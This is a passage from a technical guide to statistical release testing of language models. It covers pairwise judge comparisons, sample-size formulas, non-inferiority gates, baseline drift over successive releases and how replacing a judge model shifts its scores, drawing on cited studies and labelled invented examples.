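One convention leaves out the indecisive pairs. Another gives each model half a win for every indecisive pair, which puts the candidate at (130 + 100)/500, or 46%. The evidence is equally strong, although 46% looks milder, because the distance from 50% and the standard error shrink in the same proportion. The distance falls from 6.7 to 4 points, and the standard error from 2.9 to 1.7 points. Either convention works if the developer uses it consistently across releases and records the numbers of wins, losses and indecisive pairs.

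Developers who use more than one judge also need a rule for when a pair counts as decisive. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), which compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, counts a win under two judges only if all four verdicts agree. This rule makes each win more trustworthy but produces fewer wins.

### The sign test and McNemar's test

The sign test measures how unlikely a win share of 43% would be if the two versions were equally good:

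1. Count the wins and losses, leaving out the indecisive pairs.
2. Assume parity, so that each decisive pair is like a coin toss.
3. Calculate the chance that the tosses would split at least as unevenly as the real results, in either direction. This is the p-value.
4. If the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, conclude that the true win share is not 50%.

With 300 tosses, the expected number of wins is 150 and the standard deviation is √300/2, or 8.7. The candidate's 130 wins are 2.3 standard deviations below the expected number, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. Each swap pair counts only once, because entering its two calls as separate results would double the sample size without adding any prompts.

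McNemar's test does the same for tasks with an answer key. It leaves out the questions that both versions got right or both got wrong, and compares how many only the baseline got right with how many only the candidate got right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses the exact form, which is a sign test on those two counts.

A significant gain in this test doesn't rule out regressions. The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 fixed roughly 428 answers on MMLU-Pro and broke roughly 365, a net gain with a p-value of about 0.03.

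### How many prompts a test needs

A test that is too small can also miss a real difference. Suppose the true win share is D away from 50% and the test has m decisive pairs.

- At parity, the standard error is 0.5/√m. The test reports a difference if the observed win share is more than z1 standard errors from 50%. For a 5% significance level, z1 is 1.96.
- At the true win share, the standard error is √(0.25 − D²)/√m.
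- For the test to find the difference 80% of the time, the true win share has to lie z2 = 0.84 of these standard errors beyond the reporting threshold.

Together, these conditions give:

D = (0.5 z1 + z2 √(0.25 − D²)) / √m

Solving for m and dividing by the share of pairs that are decisive gives the number of prompts, N, where h is the share of indecisive pairs:

N = (1/(1 − h)) × ((0.5 z1 + z2 √(0.25 − D²)) / D)²

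At h = 20%, detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 980 prompts, and a shift to 53% takes about 2,700. Drops of the same size below 50% take the same number of prompts. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) derives the formula behind these estimates and also calculates exact values, which are slightly higher.

| True win share | No indecisive pairs | 10% indecisive | 20% indecisive | 30% indecisive |
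|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% or 35% | 90 | 100 | 113 | 129 |
| 60% or 40% | 199 | 222 | 249 | 285 |
| 55% or 45% | 786 | 874 | 983 | 1,123 |
| 53% or 47% | 2,189 | 2,433 | 2,737 | 3,128 |
| 52% or 48% | 4,927 | 5,475 | 6,159 | 7,039 |

*Prompts needed for an 80% chance of finding a difference at the 5% level, from Zhang and Fan. Each prompt takes two judge calls.*

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. Close versions also tend to produce more order flips, which raises h and increases the number of prompts further.

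The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect of a completed test. With 300 decisive pairs, it is about 8 points. If the true win share were 45%, a test of that size would miss the loss about 60% of the time.

Running a thousand extra prompts is affordable for single responses but may not be for agents. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that finding a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and complex runs costing $5 to $15 each, one regression check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments.

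### An audit of ten versions

Zhang and Fan examined a project whose tests were too small to detect the differences the team was looking for. The team was adapting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to teach computer science in Chinese. The audit covers ten saved versions: the original model, seven from a chain of training rounds, and two that the team retrained from the original with larger training batches.

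All ten answered 1,359 multiple-choice questions on computer science and AI. The judge, DeepSeek-flash, compared far fewer of them, running seven comparisons of answers to open questions, each in both orders and with the "production" version on one side.

| Version | Correct answers | Judge's comparison with the production version |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.86% | None |
| First training round (init) | 68.65% | Lost 39:87 |
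| Longer training (continue) | 68.43% | None |
| Weak points only (weak_focus) | 67.11% | None |
| Weak points and general data (weak_1to1) | 67.99% | None |
| Error correction (corr) | 67.92% | 69:71 in total, on 176 prompts |
| Contrasting concepts (concept_v2) | 67.48% | Close, on 40 prompts |
| New subfields (fresh) | 67.77% | Lost 55:56 |
| Retrained (r16) | 69.98% | Close |
| Retrained with fact-checked data (verified) | 70.79% | Tied 61:61 |

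*Results from Zhang and Fan. Judged comparisons used 144 prompts unless the table gives another number. The judge also compared init with the production version on 40 further prompts, where init lost 8:24.*

The verified version was 2.87 points more accurate than corr, which the team had deployed. It correctly answered 124 questions that corr got wrong, while the reverse was true of 85 (p = 0.0084). But the judge's comparison ended in a 61:61 tie, so the team discarded verified and kept corr.

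Zhang and Fan don't make it entirely clear which version the judge compared with verified. They call corr the production version but also list "production versus corr" as a judged pair. The ambiguity matters little for the accuracy gap, because every version in the chain scored 2.1 to 3.7 points below verified.

The tie was weak evidence that the versions were equal. With 122 decisive pairs, the 95% interval for the true win share runs from 41% to 59%. The test had only a 16% chance of detecting a 5-point shift, and its minimum detectable effect was 13.1 points. If the lead of 2.87 points had carried over to the 144 open questions, it would have added about four net wins. The result would then have been 63:59 instead of 61:61, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

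Zhang and Fan conclude that the judge masked a better model, but the judge may have been right about the explanations it compared. The multiple-choice questions tested facts, and two versions can explain equally well even if one answers more factual questions correctly. The judge also never compared the last six versions in the chain with the original model, so the 2.4 to 3.8 points they lost against that model don't count as a regression it missed. The clearest warning is that the judge preferred the production version over init by 87:39. If production was corr, it was no more accurate than init on the objective questions.

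Order flips were rarer when one version was clearly ahead. Their rate was 11.8% and 12.5% in the two lopsided comparisons and between 14.6% and 21.5% in the five close ones. The tied comparison (61:61) didn't have the highest rate, since only 15.3% of its pairs were indecisive for any reason. The trend fits the model of order flips, but seven comparisons are too few to establish it.

The audit also shows that an overall result can hide a targeted gain. The team trained corr to fix 39 questions on which the previous version had scored badly. The judge preferred corr 22 to 9 on those questions (p = 0.029), but the result on all 176 questions was 69 to 71.

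Zhang and Fan describe this as dilution by the 137 other questions, but dilution alone would have left the new version ahead. The subtotals imply that it lost on the other questions by 47 to 62 or 49 to 60, depending on which version the total lists first. Neither split is statistically significant, but a possible loss of that size is worth investigating. The gain may also be inflated, because the team generated the training data from its own test failures, and three test questions appeared in that data word for word.

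### Prompts, responses and repeated verdicts

Even large benchmarks often fail to separate models that perform similarly. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, divides the number of questions in a benchmark by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size. A ratio below 1 means the benchmark is too small to detect such a gap reliably.

On an older public leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons fell below 1, including every one with a gap of 2 points or less. All comparisons with gaps above 5 points passed. Among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models fell below 1, even though the benchmark has 12,032 questions.

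These calculations assume that each question adds independent evidence. When Kotawala allowed for similar results within the benchmark's 14 subjects, the number of unresolved gaps rose from 4 to 6. For one pair of models, the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621 because their difference was concentrated in a few subjects. Similarly, 20 rewordings of one refund request in a release test provide far less evidence than 20 independent prompts.

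Pairing helps because two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On the older leaderboard, testing both models on the same questions instead of separate samples reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. But common software can lead users to plan for too few questions. In Kotawala's example, a paired comparison needed 1,028 questions, but applying a simple correction to the output of three standard tools gave only 515.

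Repeating the judge's verdicts helps less than adding prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* separated uncertainty due to the limited set of prompts from uncertainty due to variation between the judge's runs on Arena-Hard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 6 of 9 neighbouring pairs of models were statistically indistinguishable, and the number would have been the same with a perfectly repeatable judge. Across the judges and benchmarks tested, variation between a judge's runs added at most one indistinguishable pair.

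Collecting new responses is more useful than judging the same ones again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in models' answers usually added more uncertainty to paired comparisons than the choice of questions did. On the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison could establish was about 11 points. Pairing reduced this to 8, and averaging several answers per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4. For the same number of responses, using new prompts is better because it reduces both kinds of uncertainty. Collecting several responses per prompt makes sense when good prompts are scarce.

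### Why "no significant loss" doesn't mean "no regression"

Suppose the candidate wins 144 of 300 decisive pairs, or 48%. The sign test gives a p-value of about 0.5, so the loss isn't statistically significant. But the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 54%, so the candidate may be slightly better than the baseline, or it may lose 58 of every 100 decisive pairs. *Judging the Judges* (2026) correctly treats such a result as a failure to find an effect at that sample size, which doesn't show that there is none.

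A gate that ships any candidate without a significant loss also rewards poor testing, because a developer can pass it by using fewer prompts. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives the example of a developer who will tolerate a loss of 0.05 and a candidate whose true score is 0.20 below the baseline's. With a standard error of 0.10, a gate that blocks only candidates with a loss significantly greater than the tolerance ships this one 56% of the time, while a gate that requires significant evidence that the loss is within the tolerance ships it less than 0.1% of the time.

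### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the candidate is unacceptably worse, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject that assumption:

1. Before running the test, choose a margin, which is the largest loss that would be acceptable. With a margin of 5 points, the lowest acceptable win share is 45%.
2. Calculate the 95% interval for the true win share.
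3. Call the candidate non-inferior only if the whole interval lies above 45%.

With 144 wins in 300, the interval starts at 42%, so the candidate fails. With a margin of 10 points, the limit would be 40% and the same candidate would pass. The developer therefore has to choose the margin before seeing the results.

Medical researchers use the same test to compare a new drug with an established one. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on choosing the margin also requires the whole interval to lie on the acceptable side of the margin. It asks for both a clinical and a statistical justification of the margin in each case, because no general rule fits every case. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the test for candidate models that are cheaper, simpler or easier to interpret than the model they would replace.

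A margin in win share is hard to judge directly, so it helps to start from prompts. Suppose the developer will accept at most 4 more losses than wins per 100 prompts:

margin = acceptable net loss / (2 × (1 − h))

This gives 0.04/1.6, or 2.5 points, if 20% of pairs are indecisive, and 3.3 points if 40% are. The amount of damage a given win share represents therefore depends on how many pairs are indecisive.

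Smaller margins require many more prompts. Even if the versions are equally good and 20% of pairs are indecisive, the developer needs about 970 prompts for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin, and about 3,900 with a 2.5-point margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points of accuracy, the smallest that its paired data could support, and advises a smaller one where mistakes have serious consequences. A developer who can't run enough prompts for the right margin should accept that the test may be inconclusive rather than widen the margin to get an answer.

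### Correcting for the judge's errors

A poor judge makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because random errors pull the measured win share towards 50%. As in the earlier example, a judge that is right on 70% of prompts turns a true win share of 40% into 46%, which is above the 45% limit. Judging more prompts would narrow the confidence interval around 46% without correcting the error.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed with people almost perfectly. This may be because such a judge has little random error, so even a slight bias looks significant.

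Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. In its simplest form:

corrected result = judge's average on all prompts + (human average − judge's average) on the labelled prompts

Suppose the judge gives the candidate a 48% win rate over 1,000 prompts, counting an indecisive pair as half a win. On 100 of these prompts, human labels give the candidate 44% and the judge gives it 50%. The judge overrates the candidate by 6 points, so the corrected win rate is 42%. The interval around the corrected rate also has to include the uncertainty in the 6-point correction, which is estimated from only 100 prompts. Arawjo's software won't make the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

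### A/A tests

An A/A test compares a model with itself, so any difference it shows is false. The developer runs the baseline twice on the same prompts, labels one set of responses as the candidate's, and puts both sets through the whole procedure. The true win share is 50%, so a result far from that points to a fault, such as always showing the baseline first or cutting off long responses in only one of the runs.

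Accuracy scores vary between runs of the same model even when no judge is involved. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.7, and its accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. A rule that treats any 3-point difference as a change would have raised a false alarm for 10 of the 45 pairs of runs. A paired test that compared the runs problem by problem raised none.

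Arnob also used the experiment to estimate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest real change the test could reliably detect. With one run of 150 problems, it was 8.2 points. Running every problem five times reduced it to 3.6 points, and Arnob estimates that 500 problems with ten runs each would reduce it to 1.4. These figures come from one small model and one kind of problem, so other developers need to measure their own.

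An A/A test can't show that the procedure would catch a real regression, because a judge that called every pair a tie would never raise a false alarm. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave two judges 102 pairs of identical responses, and neither judge named a winner. They then tested pairs in which one response was known to be better. Under a strict prompt, one of the judges picked the better response only 59% of the time, with ties counted as misses.

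A developer therefore also needs to test the gate on a version with a planted regression. In the refund example, this version could be the baseline with the refund policy deleted from its system prompt. If the gate passes that version, a pass for the real candidate is weak evidence that it has no regressions.

### Many slices and many candidates

Developers can also divide the prompts into slices, such as languages or tasks, and test each one separately. If a candidate equals the baseline in 20 independent slices, testing each at the 5% level has a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests.

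That correction makes bad releases more likely when a gate blocks releases only if it detects harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a candidate that lost slightly more than the margin in one slice and improved in all the others, with 512 examples per slice. The gate passed it in 92.7% of trials with one slice and 99.7% with 32, because the correction made each loss harder to detect.

A non-inferiority gate that required every slice to pass shipped the same candidate in only 2.6% of trials with 32 slices. This gate needs no correction for the number of slices, because an unacceptable candidate has at least one bad slice, and that slice has at most a 5% chance of passing however many others there are.

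The drawback of requiring a pass in every slice is that good candidates often fail. An acceptable candidate with an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent slices has only an 11% chance of passing in all of them. Zhang, Wu and Qian tried an even more conservative version of the gate on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test examples per digit. Every candidate failed, including some with higher average accuracy than the old model. A developer should therefore choose a few slices that matter and give each one enough prompts.

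If a developer keeps adjusting a model and testing it on the same prompts, a bad version will eventually pass by luck. Zhang, Wu and Qian ran another simulation in which all 100 candidates were unacceptable. Shipping any that passed an uncorrected test led to a bad release 97.5% of the time, and dividing the error level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) points out that the error level of McNemar's test holds only for one fixed candidate on fresh questions. Developers should therefore tune on one set of prompts and keep another for the release test.

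### Severe failures behind a good average

Suppose a candidate wins 165 of 300 decisive pairs. Most of its wins come from clearer formatting, but in three of its 135 losses it reveals another customer's address. Its 55% win share gives a privacy breach the same weight as a missing bullet point. Dividing the prompts into slices may not help if the three failures are spread across different slices.

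Even when losses are weighted by severity, enough small wins can outweigh a disastrous loss. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a system for assistants that answer from a company's documents. It blocks a release if any failure on a fixed list of critical failures occurs, such as leaked personal data or missing source documents, whatever the average score. This rule catches only failures that occur during the test, and some are too rare to appear in a few hundred prompts.

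### A gate with three outcomes

A release gate that returns only "pass" or "fail" must count a lack of evidence as one or the other. Bhardwaj adds "inconclusive" for tests with too few runs. The gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) sends narrow failures to engineers for review and rejects serious ones. Zeloni and colleagues also use a separate outcome for tests that produce no usable evidence.

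How often a release gate errs depends on its decision rule. Zeloni and colleagues simulated a simple gate that shipped a candidate if its observed pass rate was no more than 3 points below the baseline's. With 20 to 200 test cases, it shipped 29% to 42% of candidates whose true pass rate had fallen by 5 points. Their own gate calculates the probability that the true drop exceeds 3 points and sends the candidate to review if that probability is at least 40%. It still shipped 22% to 35% of the worse candidates, and it stopped 24% to 49% of candidates that hadn't changed.

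Both gates pass a candidate unless there is enough evidence of harm. By a rough calculation from the same simulation, a non-inferiority test with 200 cases and a 3-point margin would pass fewer than 1% of the worse candidates but only about 14% of the unchanged ones, so most tests of that size would be inconclusive.

For a pairwise test with a 5-point margin, a developer could write these rules:

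- **Ship** if the whole 95% interval lies above 45%, both overall and in every slice named in advance, and reviewers have found no new critical failure.
- **Hold** if the whole interval lies below 45%, either overall or in any of those slices, or if reviewers confirm a new critical failure.
- **Undecided** in every other case, including a failed A/A test or too many missing verdicts.

| Candidate's wins | Win share | 95% interval | Outcome |
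|---|---|---|---|
| 165 of 300 | 55% | 49% to 61% | Ship |
| 144 of 300 | 48% | 42% to 54% | Undecided |
| 130 of 300 | 43% | 38% to 49% | Undecided |
| 105 of 300 | 35% | 30% to 40% | Hold |
| 1,440 of 3,000 | 48% | 46% to 50% | Ship |

*Invented results under these rules, assuming that all slices pass and reviewers find no critical failures.*

The candidates with 130 and 1,440 wins are both significantly worse than the baseline. The first candidate's loss may still be smaller than the margin. The second candidate's loss is almost certainly within the margin, so it passes the gate and ships. The gate is deliberately designed to allow this, but small accepted losses can add up over several releases.

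When the outcome is undecided, the baseline stays in service while the developer reads the comparisons the candidate lost and collects more prompts. Adding prompts and retesting until the candidate passes would raise the chance of a bad release. The developer can instead run a new test on fresh prompts alone, with a limit on the number of attempts, or use a sequential test designed for repeated checks. Kotawala calculated that a method that allows checks at any time would need about 2.15 times as many questions on MMLU-Pro as a single test of fixed size.

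## Choosing and keeping the baseline and the judge

A gate that accepts small losses is safe only if the developer tracks their total. Comparing results across releases requires keeping the same baseline and judge, which takes effort. Developers replace the baseline when a newer version takes over, and they replace the judge when a better model comes out or a provider withdraws the old one.

### What "known-good" can mean

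| Baseline | Why the developer trusts it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The version now in service | Users work with it every day | Faults that nobody has reported, and losses from earlier releases |
| Responses that people have approved | Reviewers have read each one | How often the same model would have answered worse |
| An old version, frozen | It has a long record of acceptable use | Losses against the current version, once every candidate beats the old one easily |

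*Three kinds of baseline.*

With any of these baselines, a fault that both versions share, such as the same false promise of a refund, tends to produce a tie. Successive versions often have the same system prompt and much of the same training data, so such a fault can persist through many releases. Developers can look for shared faults by checking the baseline on its own before they adopt it, using code for simple rules and human reviewers for others. They can also ask the judge a second question about tied pairs, such as whether either response contradicts the policy.

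Approved responses are less likely to contain such faults, but a single approved response can be better than what the baseline usually produces. Suppose the baseline states the refund limit correctly in 80% of attempts, and reviewers approve one correct response to each of 500 refund questions. An exact copy of the baseline will answer about 100 of those questions incorrectly and lose those comparisons. If it wins half of the other 400, its win share is 40%, which looks like a regression although the model hasn't changed. Without a review, the stored response may instead be one of the baseline's rare bad ones, which makes the new version look better than it is.

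A fairer method is to collect several responses per prompt from the baseline, keep them all, including the bad ones, and draw one at random for each comparison. The approved responses can still serve as reference answers. An A/A test between fresh baseline responses and the stored ones will show whether the stored set is unusually good.

The judge may also mark down a better answer for departing from the approved response if the prompt presents that response as the ideal answer. A candidate that refuses the refund but points out that the kettle is still under warranty helps the customer more than a bare refusal, but could still lose to it. To avoid this, the prompt shouldn't reveal which of the two responses people approved.

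### Small losses over many releases

A team can compare each candidate with the previous release (a rolling baseline) or always with the same old version (a fixed baseline). The choice matters most when losses are small enough to pass the gate.

If ten releases in a row each have a win share of 48% against their predecessor, each one passes the gate with a 5-point margin, given 3,000 decisive pairs. On the Bradley–Terry scale, log-odds add up along the chain, and each release contributes ln(0.48/0.52), or −0.080. The total after ten releases is −0.80, which corresponds to a win share of 31% against the original version.

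| Release | Win share against its predecessor | Win share against the original | Gate with the original as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% | Ship |
| 2 | 48% | 46% | Undecided |
| 3 | 48% | 44% | Undecided |
| 4 | 48% | 42% | Hold |
| 5 | 48% | 40% | Hold |
| 10 | 48% | 31% | Hold |

*Invented example with 3,000 decisive pairs per test and a 5-point margin, assuming transitive preferences and measured win shares equal to the true ones.*

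The gate passes all ten releases when the baseline is rolling. When the baseline is the original model, the gate blocks the second release because the test can no longer confirm that the loss is within the margin.

Ten losses in a row are unlikely when a developer is trying to improve the model, and a gain at one release can offset a loss at another. But the gains and losses may affect different users. A model could get better at coding with every release while its answers to refund questions slowly get worse, so the developer needs the accumulated result for each important slice as well as the overall one.

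Clinical statisticians call this problem biocreep. A slightly inferior treatment passes a non-inferiority trial, becomes the standard in the next trial, and makes it easier for another inferior treatment to pass. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, identifies this risk for coronary stents and heart valves when researchers test each generation only against the previous one and allow some loss each time.

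Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated how often such losses get through. Using the margins from 174 real trials, they simulated the probability that a treatment found non-inferior was in fact worse than the standard one. The median was 56%, assuming that 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse than the standard. When they assumed that only half were worse, an average of 36% of the successful treatments still were. A candidate that passes a non-inferiority gate may therefore easily be a little worse than its baseline.

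Whether these losses accumulate depends on the conditions. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the other ten compared a new drug with an approved one. A new drug passed if its trial showed that it kept at least half of the approved drug's effect.

Biocreep was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. Between 0% and 6% of the chains led to the approval of a drug with almost no effect, depending on how good the new drugs were. The rate reached 16% when the share of patients who could benefit from this class of drugs fell steadily, and it still reached 10% in the largest trials. Biocreep was also more likely when the first trial had overestimated the first drug's effect.

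One of their variations resembles model releases more closely. Developers usually build a new version from its predecessor, so a loss in one release can carry over to the next. When the simulated drugs were on average slightly weaker than the current standard, 23% of the chains approved a nearly useless drug. None did when the average quality of new drugs was fixed instead and other conditions were the same.

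The condition that each drug's effect stays constant also has a parallel in model comparisons. An old model's weights don't change, but users' questions do, and the judge may too. A version that handled last year's requests well may therefore be a poor baseline for current ones.

The medical literature offers two remedies for biocreep. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original drug's results against a placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, which is for studies of shorter treatments, tests all the durations in the same trial. The equivalent for a release test is to set a second limit on the total decline from a fixed old version, and to run that version, the current one and the candidate on the same prompts.

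### A baseline that every candidate beats

A fixed baseline eventually becomes too weak to be useful. Suppose the current version beats it in 95% of decisive pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a candidate that wins only 20% of decisive pairs against the current version, which is a severe regression, would still win about 83% against the old baseline. A small regression would be almost impossible to detect. A candidate that wins 48% against the current version would win 94.6% against the old baseline, a drop of 0.4 points, while the standard error with 1,000 decisive pairs is 0.7 points.

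*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of reference model matters in benchmarks. Five open-weight judges each compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The researchers then ranked the models again using only their results against a single reference model, once for each of the 22.

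With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference model was Gemma 3 27B. Based on the study's reported correlation, ranking the models against it put about 5 of the 231 pairs in a different order from the full comparison. The worst reference model was o3, with about 21 pairs. It was the strongest model in the set and beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not show how the others differed. Very weak reference models caused the same problem by often losing to every other model.

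The choice of reference model affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice of judge did. For rankings, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a reference model of middling quality, which must be replaced as the other models improve. They also advise against using an outside reference when a natural baseline exists. In a release test, that baseline is the version now in service, so the decision should rest mainly on direct comparison with it. Comparison with the older version is meant to reveal accumulated losses, but it can no longer do so once nearly every candidate beats that version.

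### When comparisons don't add up

The 31% figure also depends on the assumption that the judge's preferences are transitive. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C by the amount the other two results imply.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on the AlpacaEval prompts with 20 models and two older judges. For sets of three models, they counted the prompts on which a judge's verdicts contradicted one another. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were contradictory on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. Those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo were contradictory on 21% to 23% of prompts, whatever the gap in quality.

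Position bias caused part of the problem. Judging each pair in both orders instead of one random order reduced GPT-4 Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44%. Some contradictions remained even on prompts where the order changed no verdict. Xu and colleagues suggest a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone and C to A for completeness.

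Averaged over all the prompts, no three models beat one another in a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank regardless of which of the 20 models was the baseline.

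Newer judges may be more consistent, but that 4-point gap is twice the loss at each release in the ten-release example. To learn how the tenth release compares with the original, a developer should compare the two directly. In the AlpacaEval study, comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the correlation with human rankings from 95.0% to 96.4%, after an adjustment for response length.

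With only three versions, comparing every pair is practical and provides a check on the results. If the candidate wins 48% against the current version, and the current version wins 60% against the old one, the candidate should win about 58% against the old version. If it wins only 50% on the same prompts, the gap may be noise, or the judge may be applying different criteria in different comparisons. Reading the pairs with contradictory verdicts is the quickest way to find out.

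### How a new judge changes the results

A change of judge can look like a change in the model. In the earlier example, a judge that is right 70% of the time turned a true win share of 40% into 46%, whereas a judge that is right 90% of the time would make it 42%. A developer who switched to the better judge between evaluating two equally good candidates could mistake the difference for a 4-point regression in the model.

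*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found large shifts in scores between versions of a judge when judges graded single texts. Twelve judges, including five pairs of older and newer versions, scored 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000. The average score differed between versions in all five pairs. It rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so that judge has no scores for the English essays.

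Recalibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores removed almost all of the false 133-point drop in the average score. But across the judges, the typical error on a single essay fell only from 191 points to 160, because the new version's scores had shifted more on some essays than on others, and a single correction for all essays couldn't fix that.

### Moved origin, changed order and lost resolution

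Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate the ways a new judge can differ from the old one. They replaced three open-weight judges with newer versions from the same families and had both versions score the same 348 machine learning research proposals, including some with flaws that human reviewers had confirmed. They made 14,882 judge calls in total, including those for follow-up experiments and two pairs of commercial judges.

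| Replacement | Average shift on 48 audit proposals | Average shift on other proposals | Turnover in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

*Shifts in standard deviations, from Zhang and Yang. Turnover is the share of the highest-scoring proposals that changed with the judge.*

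These results contradict the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Part of the turnover is noise, since scoring the proposals twice with the same version also changes the top 30%. On top of that, the new versions added 12 points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same extra facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gap between old and new versions, so differences in background knowledge don't seem to be the main cause.

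The researchers describe a judge's score as:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of the proposal on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and w is the weight the judge gives to each. The offset b is the judge's general leniency, and g converts the result into a score. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g.

Changing the baseline shifts every score in the same direction but keeps the proposed versions in the same order. The developer can therefore calibrate the new scores against the old ones, which Qwen came closest to doing.

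If w changes, some proposals change rank. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did and the strongest third 0.43 higher, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the average. A conversion table can't correct this, because two proposals with the same old score may get different new ones. The developer has to rescore the old material with the new judge or keep the old judge.

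If g becomes flat, the judge's scores no longer separate better outputs from worse ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and listed slightly more defects in the flawed ones, so the problem was in how it turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the judge prompt restored part of the spread, and the same model's scores for code reviews didn't bunch at one value. The remedy is to avoid that combination of judge, prompt and task, because calibration can't recover differences that are missing from the scores.

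### An audit of about 200 calls

To find out which failure has occurred, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before the new judge scores anything important. Both versions score a small anchor set, a fixed collection of examples from the same kind of work that includes known good and known flawed cases. The developer then checks for the three failures in this order:

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
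|---|---|---|
| Lost resolution | More than half of the scores are identical, or good and flawed examples differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use the new judge |
| Changed order | The two versions' rankings agree less than repeated rankings from either version do | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Moved origin | More than 10% of the examples cross the acceptance threshold | Calibrate on the anchor set |

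*The audit proposed by Zhang and Yang.*

The thresholds are conventions, and the researchers formalised them after seeing much of the data. The categories also overlap. On the larger set of proposals, even Qwen's two versions agreed less with each other than either did with itself, so the second check could have required rescoring, not just calibration.

They then applied the fixed thresholds to two new pairs of judge versions. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchor set but still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones, so the audit recommended calibration. On the larger set, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the threshold. Calibration reduced that share to 19%. In the second pair, from DeepSeek, the newer version was more lenient and also needed calibration, but the researchers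 didn't check that result on the larger set.

The audit correctly identified the kind of failure for GPT-5.5 but underestimated its size. For Gemma, it overestimated the average shift. An anchor set can therefore reveal that something is wrong, but measuring the size of the effect requires prompts that resemble the real test.

### What carries over to pairwise verdicts

Zhang and Yang tested only scores for single proposals. Their formula suggests that a change in the judge's general leniency, b, wouldn't affect pairwise judging, because it would shift both responses' scores equally and cancel out. But a pairwise judge can become more likely to favour the first response or to call a tie, which the formula doesn't cover.

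A change in w matters just as much in pairwise judging. In the refund example, a new judge that gives more weight to warmth could flip the verdict from the baseline's correct refusal to the candidate's false promise. If the judge lost resolution, it would return mostly ties or verdicts that flip when the answers swap order.

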